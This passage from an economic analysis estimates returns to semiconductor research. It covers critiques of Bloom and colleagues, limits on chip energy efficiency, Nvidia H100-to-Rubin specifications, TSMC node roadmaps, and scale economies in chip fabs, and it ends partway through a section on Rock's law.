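Bloom and colleagues' estimates of r ranged from 2.6, counting only Intel's research, to 7.3, counting all firms' research weighted by the semiconductor share of each firm's patents. The patent weighting may be too narrow. Semiconductors accounted for 75 percent of Intel's patents in 1970 but 8 percent in 2010, so the weighting excludes more than nine-tenths of Intel's research in 2010. That may be right if the output is transistors per chip, but if it is computing speed, the count should also include research on how a processor organises its work. The broad version, in which research grew 7.6 percent a year, is a better match for speed. Combined with the benchmark growth of 2004 to 2013, it gives an r of a little over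 3.

All these versions cover only chip firms and equipment makers. They leave out universities and state laboratories, and most of the work of materials suppliers and design-software firms. The American government alone spent about $6 billion on relevant research in 2019, including about $1.7 billion specific to semiconductors, according to *Sparking Innovation* (2020), a study that the consultancy Nathan Associates prepared for the Semiconductor Industry Association. Some public research has mattered a great deal. In 1996, a contract from DARPA, the defence research agency, let university scientists study the FinFET, a new transistor shape that manufacturers brought to market in 2011.

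Omitting outside research biases r only if it grew at a different rate from company research, because the calculation uses the growth of research and not its level. Suppose outside research was as large as company research in 1971, and company research then grew 18-fold. If outside research grew 5-fold, the total grew 11.5-fold and r is about 6.2. If it grew 40-fold, the total grew 29-fold and r is about 4.5. Nobody has good records showing which case is closer to the truth. Even the Semiconductor Industry Association study extrapolates its federal figures for the years before 2003.

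According to Erdil and colleagues, Bloom and colleagues gave up on a study of the falling price of light because the research behind it included work as different as electric generators and LEDs, which made it hard to match research to results. It is hardly clearer which research to count for chips.

Dividing research budgets by wages can also mismeasure how much research input the money bought. Growiec, McAdam and Muck (2023) ask whether research productivity in the wider economy would still fall steeply if economists counted research equipment as an input alongside researchers. In chip research, part of that equipment is computing, and Flamm describes how cheaper computers made it cheaper to design the next generation of chips. Suppose computing makes up a tenth of research input and its price falls by 35 percent a year relative to wages. Computing used in research then grows by about 42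 percent a year, and total research input grows by 0.9 × 6.8 + 0.1 × 42, or about 10.3 percent, which would cut r to 3.4. The one-tenth share is hypothetical, but even a small share matters when an input's price falls this quickly.

### What steady trends cannot show

Better counts would still not establish what caused the improvement. Erdil and colleagues examined this problem using yearly figures for American productivity from 1948 to 2014. Research and productivity both rose so steadily that their correlation is 0.974. With series this similar, researchers can estimate little beyond the ratio λ/β. As a rule of thumb, the effective number of observations is the actual number multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation. Since 1 − 0.974² is about 0.05, the 67 years of data are equivalent to about three independent observations.

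They then fitted a version of the law of motion that allows for random disturbances. The best fit had λ at 1.33 (standard error about 0.8) and β at 5.42 (standard error about 2.5). They repeated the fit 100 times by bootstrapping, which simulates how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample. Six fits produced a negative λ, which would mean that research slows progress. Excluding those, the ratio r was about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.056, which is fairly precise if research has an effect at all. But they could not rule out that λ is 0, which would mean that research has no effect (p = 0.13). In their view, anyone who believes that research drove American productivity needs reasons from outside these data, and a similar criticism applies to the other fields that Bloom and colleagues studied.

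The chip data are even less informative on this point. Bloom and colleagues assumed that transistor growth was a constant 35 percent a year, which leaves no variation for research to explain. Any other quantity that grew steadily would fit just as well. But the evidence from outside the data that research has an effect is much stronger for chips than for the whole economy, because engineers can often trace an improvement such as the FinFET to the laboratory where it began. A λ of 0 is therefore not credible for chips, though it is uncertain how much other causes contributed.

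One possible cause is progress in other fields. Bloom and colleagues mention that a discovery in an unrelated branch of materials science might improve chips. They consider such spillovers harmless to their argument, and they are right, because spillovers make chip research look more productive and they still found that its productivity fell. But the same spillovers bias r upward. Another possible cause is a growing market, which gives manufacturers more production experience and may thereby lower costs without formal research.

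Suppose these causes alone would have raised transistor counts by 15 percent a year. Chip research would then account for the other 20 percentage points, and r would be 2.9. Other causes would have to supply about 28 of the 35 points for r to fall to 1. Undercounted research could hardly bring r down that far, because research would have to have grown by 35 percent a year, or more than 3 million-fold over the 43 years.

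Causation may also run from chips to research, since better chips bring in revenue that pays for more research. In the Semiconductor Industry Association study, a 1 percent rise in chip sales goes with a 0.75 percent rise in private chip research the following year, which is some evidence for this feedback. If the law of motion holds, the feedback does not distort r, because the ratio on a steady path is the same whatever makes research grow. But it could make research and chips grow together even if research did little to improve chips, so their joint growth is poor evidence for the law.

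The same study set out to measure how private research affects Moore's law, which would have been a useful independent check. It ran no regression for that step. Nathan Associates took the 18-fold figure from Bloom and colleagues and inferred that private research must double every ten years to keep the law going. Its own regressions cover other links in the chain:

- A 1 percent rise in federal chip research goes with a 0.42 percent rise in private chip research five years later.
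- A 1 percent rise in private chip research goes with a 0.5 percent rise in the value added of the American computer and electronics industry.

Each regression has only 17 observations. Judging by the dates of the data, seven of the federal figures in the regression on private research are extrapolations. Value added is measured in money, so it reflects prices and profit margins as well as compute output. The value-added regression also has a negative coefficient on capital spending. Building factories should not shrink the industry, so this suggests that the regression reflects something other than the effect of inputs on output.

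### Objections to "harder to find"

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues criticize the whole of Bloom et al's paper, and several of their objections have no bearing on chips. They argue that economy-wide productivity is a terrible measure of innovation, since American productivity fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982 while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. They object that Bloom et al measure progress in percentages for chips and crops but in added years for life expectancy. They also doubt that any single technology can show whether ideas in general are getting harder to find, because new technologies replace exhausted ones.

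Their objection to the unit of an idea does concern chips. Equitable Growth made much the same point, that research has become less productive if progress is measured in percentages but far more productive if it is measured in added transistors. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, likewise stress that the conclusion depends on a particular conception of ideas. None of this changes r, which compares doublings of research with doublings of performance and does not require counting ideas.

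Guzey and colleagues' recount of chip research matters more. They make four adjustments in turn, and the last column of the table shows how each would change r.

| Cumulative adjustment | Change in research, 1971–2014 | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18-fold rise | 5.1 |
| Count only semiconductor research, judged by patents | 8-fold rise | 7.3 |
| Halve the rise, because more of that research now concerns solar cells, sensors and other uses | 4-fold rise | 11 |
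| Divide by four, because the best people moved to software | No change | No finite value |
| Halve again, because older companies are slower | Fall by half | No meaningful value |

These adjustments make r larger, until research stops growing and the ratio is undefined. If research barely grew while chips kept improving exponentially, a small increase in research produced large improvements in chips. The critique therefore casts doubt on the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, but it is no reason to think that returns to chip research are low.

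The patent adjustment is the only one based on chip-industry data. Guzey and colleagues suppose the factors of two. They derive the talent factor from studies of mathematically gifted young people, in which those in the top 0.25 percent were at least six times as likely to obtain a patent or a scientific doctorate as those just inside the top 1 percent. They assume that the typical chip researcher fell half a percentage point on this scale. They present the exercise as a robustness test, and they think it extremely unlikely that the research needed to double transistor counts stayed constant.

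Researcher talent is the most serious of these points. Bloom and colleagues use their wage adjustment to account for it, but Guzey and colleagues answer that pay varies much less than ability, so money spent on weaker researchers buys fewer ideas than the adjustment implies. If they are right, effective research grew more slowly than 6.8 percent a year and r is above 5.

In a September 2021 reply, which the critics printed with their essay, Bloom and his co-authors ask whether anyone really believes that the effective number of researchers working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005. They agree that ideas have no natural unit and say that this is why they study exponential growth. They add that where growth is merely linear, exponential growth must be even harder to achieve. Their reply is convincing about the direction of the trend, but they do not defend the figure of 18, on which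 r depends.

### Rising returns in American manufacturing

Evidence from individual companies seems to contradict the claim that research is becoming less productive. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, used confidential census records on American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, with more than 670,000 plant-year observations. They compared each plant's productivity with its parent company's research in the previous year. Doubling a company's research was associated with about 0.7 percent higher productivity in 1977–1991 and about 1.3 percent in 2008–2018. Over the same time, the yearly return on an extra dollar of accumulated research rose from 8.8 to 23.5 percent, assuming research loses 15 percent of its value each year. The return also rose at every other rate of loss they tried.

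They ask why companies kept raising their research budgets if research was becoming so much less productive. They explain this by arguing that research has become more effective but also makes rivals' products obsolete sooner. They reach this explanation partly by ruling out alternatives, since neither the cost of research nor interest rates rose enough to account for a doubling of returns. They also find that companies' research responds more strongly to rivals' research than it used to.

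The study has no separate estimate for chips. The effect of research did not differ significantly across three broad groups of manufacturers, one of which combines electronics with metals, machinery and vehicles. Research had about twice the effect in industries that invest heavily in computers, but that grouping is based on how industries operate rather than what they produce.

The small percentages also do not conflict with an r of 5, because they compare one company's research with the revenue its plants get from given inputs, whereas r compares the whole industry's research with the computing that everyone obtains. A chip designer's revenue leaves out most of the benefit to its customers and to competitors who learn from its work. Revenue also has to be adjusted for price changes, so an error in the official microprocessor price index would distort the measured productivity of chip plants.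 A processor can lose its commercial value within a few years while its successor reuses much of what engineers learned in designing it. Faster obsolescence cuts the designer's profit without undoing the gain in computing.

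## Whether research returns are falling as chips near physical limits

The estimate that r is about 5 covers 1971 to 2014. AI chips have kept improving quickly since then, but smaller transistors now account for a modest part of the gain. Much of the rest comes from design changes that engineers can make only once or a few times, so further research may not sustain the recent pace.

### Where past gains came from

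Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors were also faster and used less energy. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, explained why in 1974, and engineers call the pattern Dennard scaling. If a manufacturer reduces every dimension of a transistor and its voltage by 30 percent, the energy of one switch falls to 0.7³, or about a third, because it is proportional to the transistor's capacitance times the square of its voltage. The transistor can also switch about 1.4 times as often, so its power halves. Its area halves too, so a chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, and gives off no more heat than before.

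Lowering the voltage as transistors shrank stopped working because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates that leakage rose from about 0.01 percent of switching power in chips with 1-micrometre features to roughly 10 percent at 100 nanometres. Manufacturers could still double the number of transistors on a chip, but heat now limited how fast the transistors could run. Microprocessor performance grew by 52 percent a year from 1984 to 2003, 23 percent a year until 2011 and 9 percent a year until 2014, according to textbook data in the Soft Machines blog post *Eroom's law strikes again*.

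AI chips escaped most of this slowdown because neural networks consist largely of multiplications that can run at the same time. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024), a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, reports that the speed of a single chip at running trained models rose 5,000-fold in 12 years, from the K20X to the B200. The talk divides this increase among five sources, whose separate gains multiply to about 4,800. The last column of the table covers whether each gain could happen again.

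| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings | Room for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 | 5 | Two more halvings would reach a single bit |
| Instructions that each do more arithmetic | 12.5 | 3.6 | Very little |
| Manufacturing, from 28 to 4 nanometres | 3 | 1.6 | Yes, but more slowly |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 | 1 | Only if models work with more zeros |
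| More silicon per chip | 2 | 1 | Yes, at the cost of more silicon |

Shorter numbers help because they take less memory and because the circuit that multiplies two numbers shrinks roughly with the square of their length. Neural networks tolerate the rounding errors well, but numbers can't be shortened below one bit.

Chip designers have already achieved most of the energy savings available from putting more arithmetic into each instruction. Dally estimates that a processor spends about 30 picojoules fetching and decoding an instruction, however much arithmetic the instruction contains. For a single 16-bit multiply-and-add, this overhead was 20 times the energy of the arithmetic. Nvidia's newer instructions multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which cuts the overhead to 16 percent of the arithmetic energy. Removing the rest would save only about 14 percent of the total energy.

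Dally's factor of 3 probably understates what manufacturing contributed. The K40, from the same generation as the K20X, has 7.1 billion transistors on 551 square millimetres, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast*. The H100 has 80 billion on 814 square millimetres, or 7.6 times as many per square millimetre. Designers needed those extra transistors to build the matrix circuits, so part of the gain in the table's second row also depended on better manufacturing.

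### From the H100 to Rubin

Published specifications allow a similar split for two recent Nvidia generations, the H100, launched in 2022, and Rubin, now in full production. The performance figures below come from Nvidia's H100 datasheet and Rubin specifications and are in petaFLOP/s (10¹⁵ operations per second). They exclude the doubling that the H100 datasheet includes for skipping zeros.

| | H100 | Rubin | Ratio |
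|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 80 billion | 336 billion | 4.2 |
| Silicon area | 814 mm² | about 1,600 mm² | 2.0 |
| Power | 700 W | 1,800 to 2,300 W | 2.6 to 3.3 |
| 16-bit performance | 0.99 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 8-bit performance | 1.98 | 17.5 | 8.8 |
| 4-bit performance | Not offered | 35 | |

With each chip using its shortest floating-point format, Rubin is 17.7 times as fast. The gain is the product of four factors:

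- twice the silicon area, because Rubin joins two dies of around 800 square millimetres each;
- 2.1 times as many transistors per square millimetre;
- 2.1 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per transistor, from better design and any change in clock speed;
- twice the speed from using 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones.

At 16-bit precision, Rubin is 4 times as fast with 4.2 times as many transistors, so each transistor does slightly less 16-bit work than before. Nvidia's design gains were in lower-precision arithmetic, which helps AI companies only if their models run well at that precision.

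The density figure may be too high, because the transistor total may include two small input-output tiles that the area leaves out. AgentWiki's *Nvidia Vera Rubin* is the source for these tiles and for the power range. It is less reliable than a datasheet, but the range is plausible because NVIDIA puts 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU including the equipment around it. If the range is right, 16-bit performance per watt rose by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.6 in about four years.

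Adding silicon and power to a chip raises its performance but doesn't make computing proportionally cheaper. A lithography machine can't print a die much larger than 800 square millimetres, so Nvidia now joins dies together. TSMC (2026) plans to make packages with about ten large compute dies in 2028. Such a package would have five times Rubin's compute silicon but would also use five times as much wafer area.

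### What the newest nodes offer

Shrinking transistors will improve future chips less than it improved past ones. TSMC's N2 process entered volume production in 2025, and its successor, A14, is due in 2028. Compared with N2, A14 will offer up to 15 percent more speed at the same power, or use up to 30 percent less power at the same speed, according to TSMC (2025). Density for a typical mixture of circuits will rise by 20 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). At that rate, density would double about every 11 years, whereas until 2014 it doubled with each new node, every two or three years. A variant called A13, due in 2029, will reduce area by another 6 percent.

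Energy efficiency is improving faster than density. TSMC expects A12, a 2029 process that delivers power through the back of the wafer, to be 2.3 times as energy-efficient as its current N3P, according to *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. That would be an improvement of 18 percent a year over about five years.

On-chip memory (SRAM) has been a weak point in recent shrinks. Splitting Infinity's *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* quotes the AI researcher Tim Dettmers, who argues that smaller memory cells no longer make processors faster and that moving data is now the main limit on matrix arithmetic. IT之家 reports that A14 will fit 28 percent more memory into a given area than N2P, an improved version of N2. That gain is slightly larger than the one for logic circuits, so memory cells have started shrinking again, but this alone does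 not answer Dettmers's point about speed.

New nodes also cost more. *Defying Moore*, an article in the journal *Communications of the ACM*, gives estimates relative to TSMC-style 12-nanometre technology.

| Node | Wafer price | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 nm | 1.69 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 5 nm | 2.11 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| 3 nm | 2.62 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

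Over three node changes, the cost of a transistor fell by half, to 0.50 of its starting value. Under the old pattern of halving at each node, it would have fallen to 0.125. The columns are slightly inconsistent, since multiplying wafer price by area gives 0.37 at 3 nanometres instead of 0.50, but either figure shows a large slowdown. The step from 5 to 3 nanometres raised the wafer price by 24 percent. If the step from N2 to A14 does the same, a 20 percent gain in density will not offset the increase, and transistors will become slightly more expensive.

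TSMC is also raising its prices, by up to 10 percent from the start of 2027 according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes*, or by up to 20 percent next year according to IT之家. These increases may partly reflect strong demand, so they do not show that production has become more expensive.

Manufacturers disagree about whether to pay for finer lithography. ASML's latest machines, called High-NA, print smaller features by collecting light over a wider angle. Intel plans to use them for its 14A process from 2027 or 2028, according to Tom's Hardware. TSMC intends to do without them through 2029, and Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president there, calls them "very, very expensive".

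Even a large improvement in transistors may do little for some AI work. *Defying Moore* divides a program's running time into work limited by arithmetic, by memory bandwidth and by delays. For a typical language model, the shares are 64, 26 and 10 percent. Moving a chip of fixed size from 12 to 3 nanometres speeds up the arithmetic 14.5-fold, but without faster memory the bandwidth-limited work takes as long as before, so the whole program runs at most 2.9 times as fast. The paper's model was fairly accurate when tested against measurements on two Nvidia chips, predicting a 2.3-fold speed-up on one language model where the measured figure was 2.1. However, it deliberately holds memory bandwidth constant, and chipmakers have been increasing it. Nvidia lists up to 22 terabytes per second for Rubin, against 3.35 for the H100.

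### A recent estimate of r

Estimating a recent value of r requires growth rates for both output and research. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and has roughly 200 times the performance. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much performance, which is growth of 40 percent a year, compounded continuously over nine years. Epoch AI measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so halving the bits does not raise measured performance if it only doubles the speed. The measure does include the gain from matrix instructions.

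Research growth is harder to establish. Bloom and colleagues' count stops in 2014, and Davidson's figure of 5.4 percent a year rests partly on extrapolation. The boom in AI chips has probably made research grow faster since then. The next table therefore divides three measures of output by three possible rates of research growth.

| Output | Yearly growth | r if research grows 5.4% | r if 6.8% | r if 10% |
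|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip performance per dollar, 2016–2025 | 40% | 7.4 | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| Transistors per dollar of wafer, 16 nm to 3 nm | 12% to 16% | 2.2 to 3.0 | 1.8 to 2.4 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Transistor density, N2 to A14 (planned) | 6% | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The second row assumes that seven years separate the two nodes. Its range comes from the two ways of calculating transistor cost in *Defying Moore*. With research growing at 6.8 percent, the same method gave an r of 5.1 for nodes from the two decades before 2014, so the returns visible in manufacturing have fallen by more than half.

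For AI computing as a whole, r does not seem to have fallen yet. Research would have had to grow 37-fold between 2016 and 2025 to bring r down to 1. But much of the gain in the top row came from matrix instructions, and that source of improvement is largely used up. The row also compares only two chips and uses their selling prices, so a change in Nvidia's profit margin would alter the result.

As Shulman told Patel, a slowdown in chips need not mean an equal fall in r, because research growth has slowed too. If performance growth dropped from 35 to 20 percent a year while research growth dropped from 6.8 to 4 percent, r would still be about 5. Soft Machines provides some evidence that research did slow. It finds that real research spending levelled off around 2000, shortly before growth in processor performance slowed, and rose again from 2010.

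Soft Machines also offers a way to allow for the slowdown in research, since the calculation doesn't require research to grow steadily. The research spending needed to double processor performance rose by about 18 percent a year. In the law of motion with λ = 1, that spending is proportional to A^β, so β is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of performance. The textbook figures imply that performance grew at an average continuous rate of 32 percent a year between 1988 and 2014. Converting the 18 percent to a continuous rate gives a β of about 0.52 and an r of about 1.9. This suggests that returns for general-purpose processors had fallen well below 5, though still above 1, and that part of the higher figure for AI chips comes from work that suits parallel hardware.

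### How much room is left

Physics limits how many operations a chip can perform per joule. Ho and colleagues estimate this limit for CMOS, the type of transistor circuit in nearly all processors. They start from Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A transistor that used little more than this would make frequent errors because random thermal motion could flip its bits, so reliable switching needs perhaps 10 to 100 times as much energy.

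A 4-bit multiplication requires at least about 30 transistors to switch, and up to 3,000 when control circuits are included. Chips also use energy to charge the wires that carry data. A wire's capacitance per centimetre hardly changes as it gets thinner, and sending one bit across a chip already takes about four times as much energy as a 16-bit operation. Ho and colleagues combine these energy requirements to estimate a ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. A summary of their work gives a range of 50 to 1,000 times.

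Rubin's specifications imply 1.5 to 1.9 × 10¹³ such operations per joule, which leaves a gap of roughly 240- to 310-fold. The gap is no smaller than the 2023 estimate because Ho and colleagues credited existing chips with more efficient 4-bit arithmetic than Rubin achieves. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, as they report for recent GPUs, a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years.

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use this 200-fold figure, rounded to 2 orders of magnitude, for the current paradigm, then estimate how far a different technology could go. Landauer's principle allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. An 8-bit operation erases about 10 bits, since it takes in two numbers and puts out one, so the limit is about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips now perform about 10¹³ operations per joule,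 which leaves room for about 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement. This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out the energy needed for wires and reliability. Ho and colleagues' allowance for reliable switching alone would remove 1 to 2 orders of magnitude. In principle, reversible computing could pass the limit by not erasing information, but it would need very different circuits.

Others expect progress to stop sooner. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* argues that transistors will stop shrinking by the time their key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometres. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* is more optimistic about how much room remains, but notes that the industry's own roadmap also warns of a minimum useful transistor size, whatever tools manufacturers use. Splitting Infinity predicts that the cost of computing will flatten out in perhaps 30 years. It argues that other technologies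 probably won't take over, because optical components are 10 to 100 times as large as transistors and analogue circuits accumulate errors. That argument is based on past failures, so it can't rule out a technology that nobody has made work yet.

Soft Machines predicted instead that progress would end for economic reasons, because each doubling of processor performance would soon cost more than $100 billion in research and companies would stop paying for it. But the market has grown enormously since then, and Nvidia's sales in its 2026 fiscal year alone were more than twice that sum. A larger industry can fund more research, so it can keep improving chips even as returns fall.

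The physical ceiling nevertheless makes an r of 5 hard to sustain. A 200-fold gain is 7.6 doublings, so at r = 5 the industry would reach the CMOS limit after increasing its research only about threefold. Cheaper chips and buildings could raise computing per dollar further, but even if they were free, the extra gain would be only 10- to 20-fold, because *Splitting Infinity* puts energy at 5 to 10 percent of a data centre's costs. At r = 5, the industry would exhaust both gains after increasing its research about fivefold. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), each doubling of research will probably still bring more than one doubling of performance per dollar, even as r falls.

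## Scale economies inside the chip factory

Compute output depends on the number of chips and the performance of each one. If the industry doubles its fabs, machines and workers without changing its technology, it makes 2^b times as many chips. When b is 1, the number of chips doubles. Larger factories could push b above 1, because some of a chipmaker's costs stay the same however many wafers it processes.

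### Costs that do not grow with output

Companies pay for a chip's design, its masks and the manufacturing process before they sell any chips. In the 1980s this preparatory work could cost $100 million for a new microprocessor, according to Pozdena, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. At the newest nodes, a set of masks alone can now cost tens of millions of dollars, according to the industry website AnySilicon. A $30 million set would add $3,000 to the cost of each wafer in an order of 10,000 wafers, but only $30 in an order of a million.

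Process development is a larger expense. TSMC spent $6.4 billion on research and development in 2024, according to ICLE's *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a think-tank paper on competition in chipmaking. TSMC shipped 12.9 million wafers that year, so research and development cost about $500 per wafer. A company that shipped half as many wafers but developed the same processes would spend about $1,000 per wafer. For comparison, TSMC's revenue in 2025 was about $8,100 per wafer.

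But design and process development are research, and r already measures what research achieves. If the industry doubles its research budgets along with its factories, research spending per wafer stays the same, and the benefit is better chips. Including a saving on research in b would count the benefit of research twice, so b should cover only the gains from making more of the same chips.

Some costs inside the fab also grow more slowly than output. One management team can run a larger plant, and a company with empty clean-room space can add machines without putting up another building. But Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *TSMC’s 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, estimate that equipment makes up about 80 percent of a fab's initial cost. The potential savings from size therefore depend mostly on how efficiently a larger fab can use its machines.

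### Machines that must match one another

A fab can't buy half a lithography machine, and different machines work at different speeds. The Memory Guy's *Why are NAND Flash Fabs so Huge?* illustrates the problem with an imaginary factory that paints wafers. A sander handles three wafers an hour, a painting machine two and a dryer seven. The smallest factory that keeps every machine fully busy makes 42 wafers an hour, because 42 is the smallest number divisible by two, three and seven. The table extends the example to other factory sizes.

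| Wafers per hour | Sanders | Painting machines | Dryers | Machines per hourly wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 42 | 14 | 21 | 6 | 0.98 |
| 84 | 28 | 42 | 12 | 0.98 |

The smallest factory needs about 50 percent more machines relative to its output than the largest. At six wafers an hour, a factory needs almost none of these extra machines, and doubling output from 42 to 84 wafers an hour brings no further savings. Real fabs are much harder to balance because wafers return to the same machines many times and machines break down.

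Scotten Jones, president of the cost-modelling firm IC Knowledge, estimated that the cost per wafer is 50 percent higher in a fab that processes 8,000 wafers a month than in one that processes a million. He put the difference at 5 percent for a fab that processes 70,000 wafers a month and 1 percent for one that processes 250,000.

These figures imply values for b. If the cost per wafer is proportional to (size)^(−e), total cost is proportional to (size)^(1−e). With constant input prices, total cost measures the quantity of inputs, so b = 1/(1−e).

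| Growth in wafers per month | Fall in unit cost per doubling of size | b | Output after doubling all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 to 70,000 | 11% | 1.20 | 2.29 times |
| 70,000 to 250,000 | 2% | 1.03 | 2.04 times |
| 250,000 to 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 1.01 | 2.01 times |

A factory's minimum efficient scale is the size at which its unit cost stops falling appreciably. For flash memory, it seems to be around 70,000 to 100,000 wafers a month. The Memory Guy gives 60,000 wafers a month as an efficient volume for DRAM, the working memory of computers, because DRAM fabs use many different tools.

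Many memory makers have built beyond this point. The Chip Insider's *Megafabs* (2008) argues that the reasons for building fabs of 80,000 wafers a month or more are mostly managerial, rather than simple economies of scale. Most fabs lose efficiency above 93 percent of capacity, so a fab with a capacity of 100,000 wafers a month has 7,000 in reserve for urgent orders or breakdowns. Engineers in one large plant can also share solutions to yield problems more easily. And because memory prices can fall by 5 percent a week, a company that sells a large volume early gets higher prices than its rivals. This last advantage comes at the rivals' expense and does not increase the number of chips produced per machine.

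### The cost of a half-empty fab

A fab's unit cost depends far more on how busy it is than on whether it is large or very large. The firm IBS estimates that a 2-nanometre fab with a capacity of 50,000 wafers a month costs about $28 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. Suppose that equipment makes up 80 percent of this and buildings the rest. Suppose also that the owner writes off the equipment over five years, the period used in an example in Learn Semis' *Business And Economics*, and the buildings over 20. Annual depreciation is then $4.48 billion for the equipment and $0.28 billion for the buildings, or about $7,900 per wafer at the full capacity of 600,000 wafers a year.

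Depreciation is about half the cost of processing a flash-memory wafer. If the same is true here, other costs at full capacity equal depreciation, at $7,900. Patel and Ahmad attribute more than 60 percent of operating costs to materials, chemicals, tool maintenance and energy. The example treats 60 percent as varying with output and the rest as fixed.

| Cost per wafer | Full, 50,000 a month | Half full, 25,000 a month |
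|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $7,900 | $15,900 |
| Other fixed costs | $3,200 | $6,300 |
| Costs that vary with output | $4,800 | $4,800 |
| Total | $15,900 | $27,000 |

Running a fab half full raises the cost of a wafer by 70 percent. Building a second, identical fab and filling it leaves the cost at $15,900. If the company instead builds one fab for 100,000 wafers a month, interpolating between points in the IC Knowledge model suggests the cost would fall roughly 6 percent, to about $14,900. The model describes flash memory, so it is only a rough guide for processors.

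A company that fills a half-empty fab gets more output without doubling its machines, so the gain is not a measure of returns to scale. But size can help a company keep its machines busy. As ICLE explains, a manufacturer serving many chip designers can combine orders that rise and fall at different times. If 100 equally large customers each have orders that vary independently by 30 percent, total orders vary by only 3 percent. The advantage shrinks in a slump, when most customers cut their orders together.

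### Larger wafers

Chipmakers have also gained from scale by processing larger wafers. A 300-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200-millimetre one, so it holds at least 2.25 times as many chips of the same size. Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV Is Key To 450mm Wafers* explains that etching, deposition and cleaning treat the whole wafer at once. A larger wafer therefore spreads the cost of each of these steps over more chips. Lithography gains little because the machine exposes the wafer one small area at a time.

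A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let s be lithography's share of the cost, and k the factor by which the other steps become more expensive per wafer. If lithography costs the same per unit of area as before, the saving per unit of area is

(1 − s) × (1 − k/2.25).

SemiAnalysis' *Die Size And Reticle Conundrum* puts lithography at nearly a third of the cost of a 5-nanometre-class wafer in an illustrative breakdown. With s at one third, the saving is 28 percent if k is 1.3 and 13 percent if k is 1.8. If k is 3, costs rise by 22 percent.

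Manufacturers began using 300-millimetre wafers in 2000. Semiconductor Engineering's *Why the Big Players Like 450mm Wafers* says that past moves to larger wafers reduced manufacturing costs by 30 percent, while IC Insights' *Companies Maximize 300mm, 200mm Wafers; Slow Progress on 450mm* (2015) estimates the reduction at more than 20 percent per unit of area.

Intel, Samsung and TSMC hoped to repeat the gain and agreed in 2008 to work towards 450-millimetre wafers, which again have 2.25 times the area of the previous size (*Intel, Samsung Electronics, TSMC reach agreement for 450 mm wafer manufacturing transition*). But forecasts of the saving differed widely. *Setting the record straight on 450mm vs. 300mm* (Scotten Jones, 2010) calculates a saving of 29 percent if every tool processed as many wafers per hour as before, and 14 percent at the lower speeds that equipment makers expected from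 some tools. It assumes that tools would cost 1.3 times as much on average. *How Much Cost Reduction Will 450mm Wafers Provide* (McLellan, 2012) collects estimates that range from a 30 percent saving to an increase in costs, partly because some people expected tools to cost three times as much.

The project collapsed before anyone could test these forecasts in mass production. Toolmakers would have had to redesign every kind of machine, since a fab can't open if the machine for even one step is missing. They would also have had to pay for much of this work, even though their customers would then have needed fewer machines for the same output. McLellan (2022) recounts in *Whatever Happened to 450mm Wafers?* that Intel, one of the main backers, had a half-used factory network and an empty fab building in 2014, and withdrew its staff from the project. TSMC backed off and toolmakers suspended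 their development work.

Larger wafers save money only at high volume. A 450-millimetre fab would have made at least twice as many chips as a 300-millimetre one, so demand for those chips had to double before the fab was worth building. The industry's failure to adopt 450-millimetre wafers therefore does not prove that the technical savings were exhausted. But it has left the industry using the same wafer size for a quarter of a century, and doubling output today would not bring the saving that earlier moves to larger wafers did.

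### Rock's law

The high cost of a new fab might seem to show that returns are now decreasing. According to Conversable Economist (2025), Intel co-founder Gordon Moore credited Intel board member Arthur Rock with the rule that the cost of a fab doubles every four years.

A fab cost about $4 million around 1970, or $31 million in 2024 dollars, according to SemiWiki. If that $4 million had doubled every four years, a fab would cost about $66 billion in 2026, much more than the projects below cost.

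| Project | Total cost | Fabs | Cost per fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Phoenix, original plan | $65 billion | 3 | $21.7 billion |
| TSMC, Arizona, July 2026 addition | $100 billion, including packaging plants | At least 4 | Up to $25 billion |
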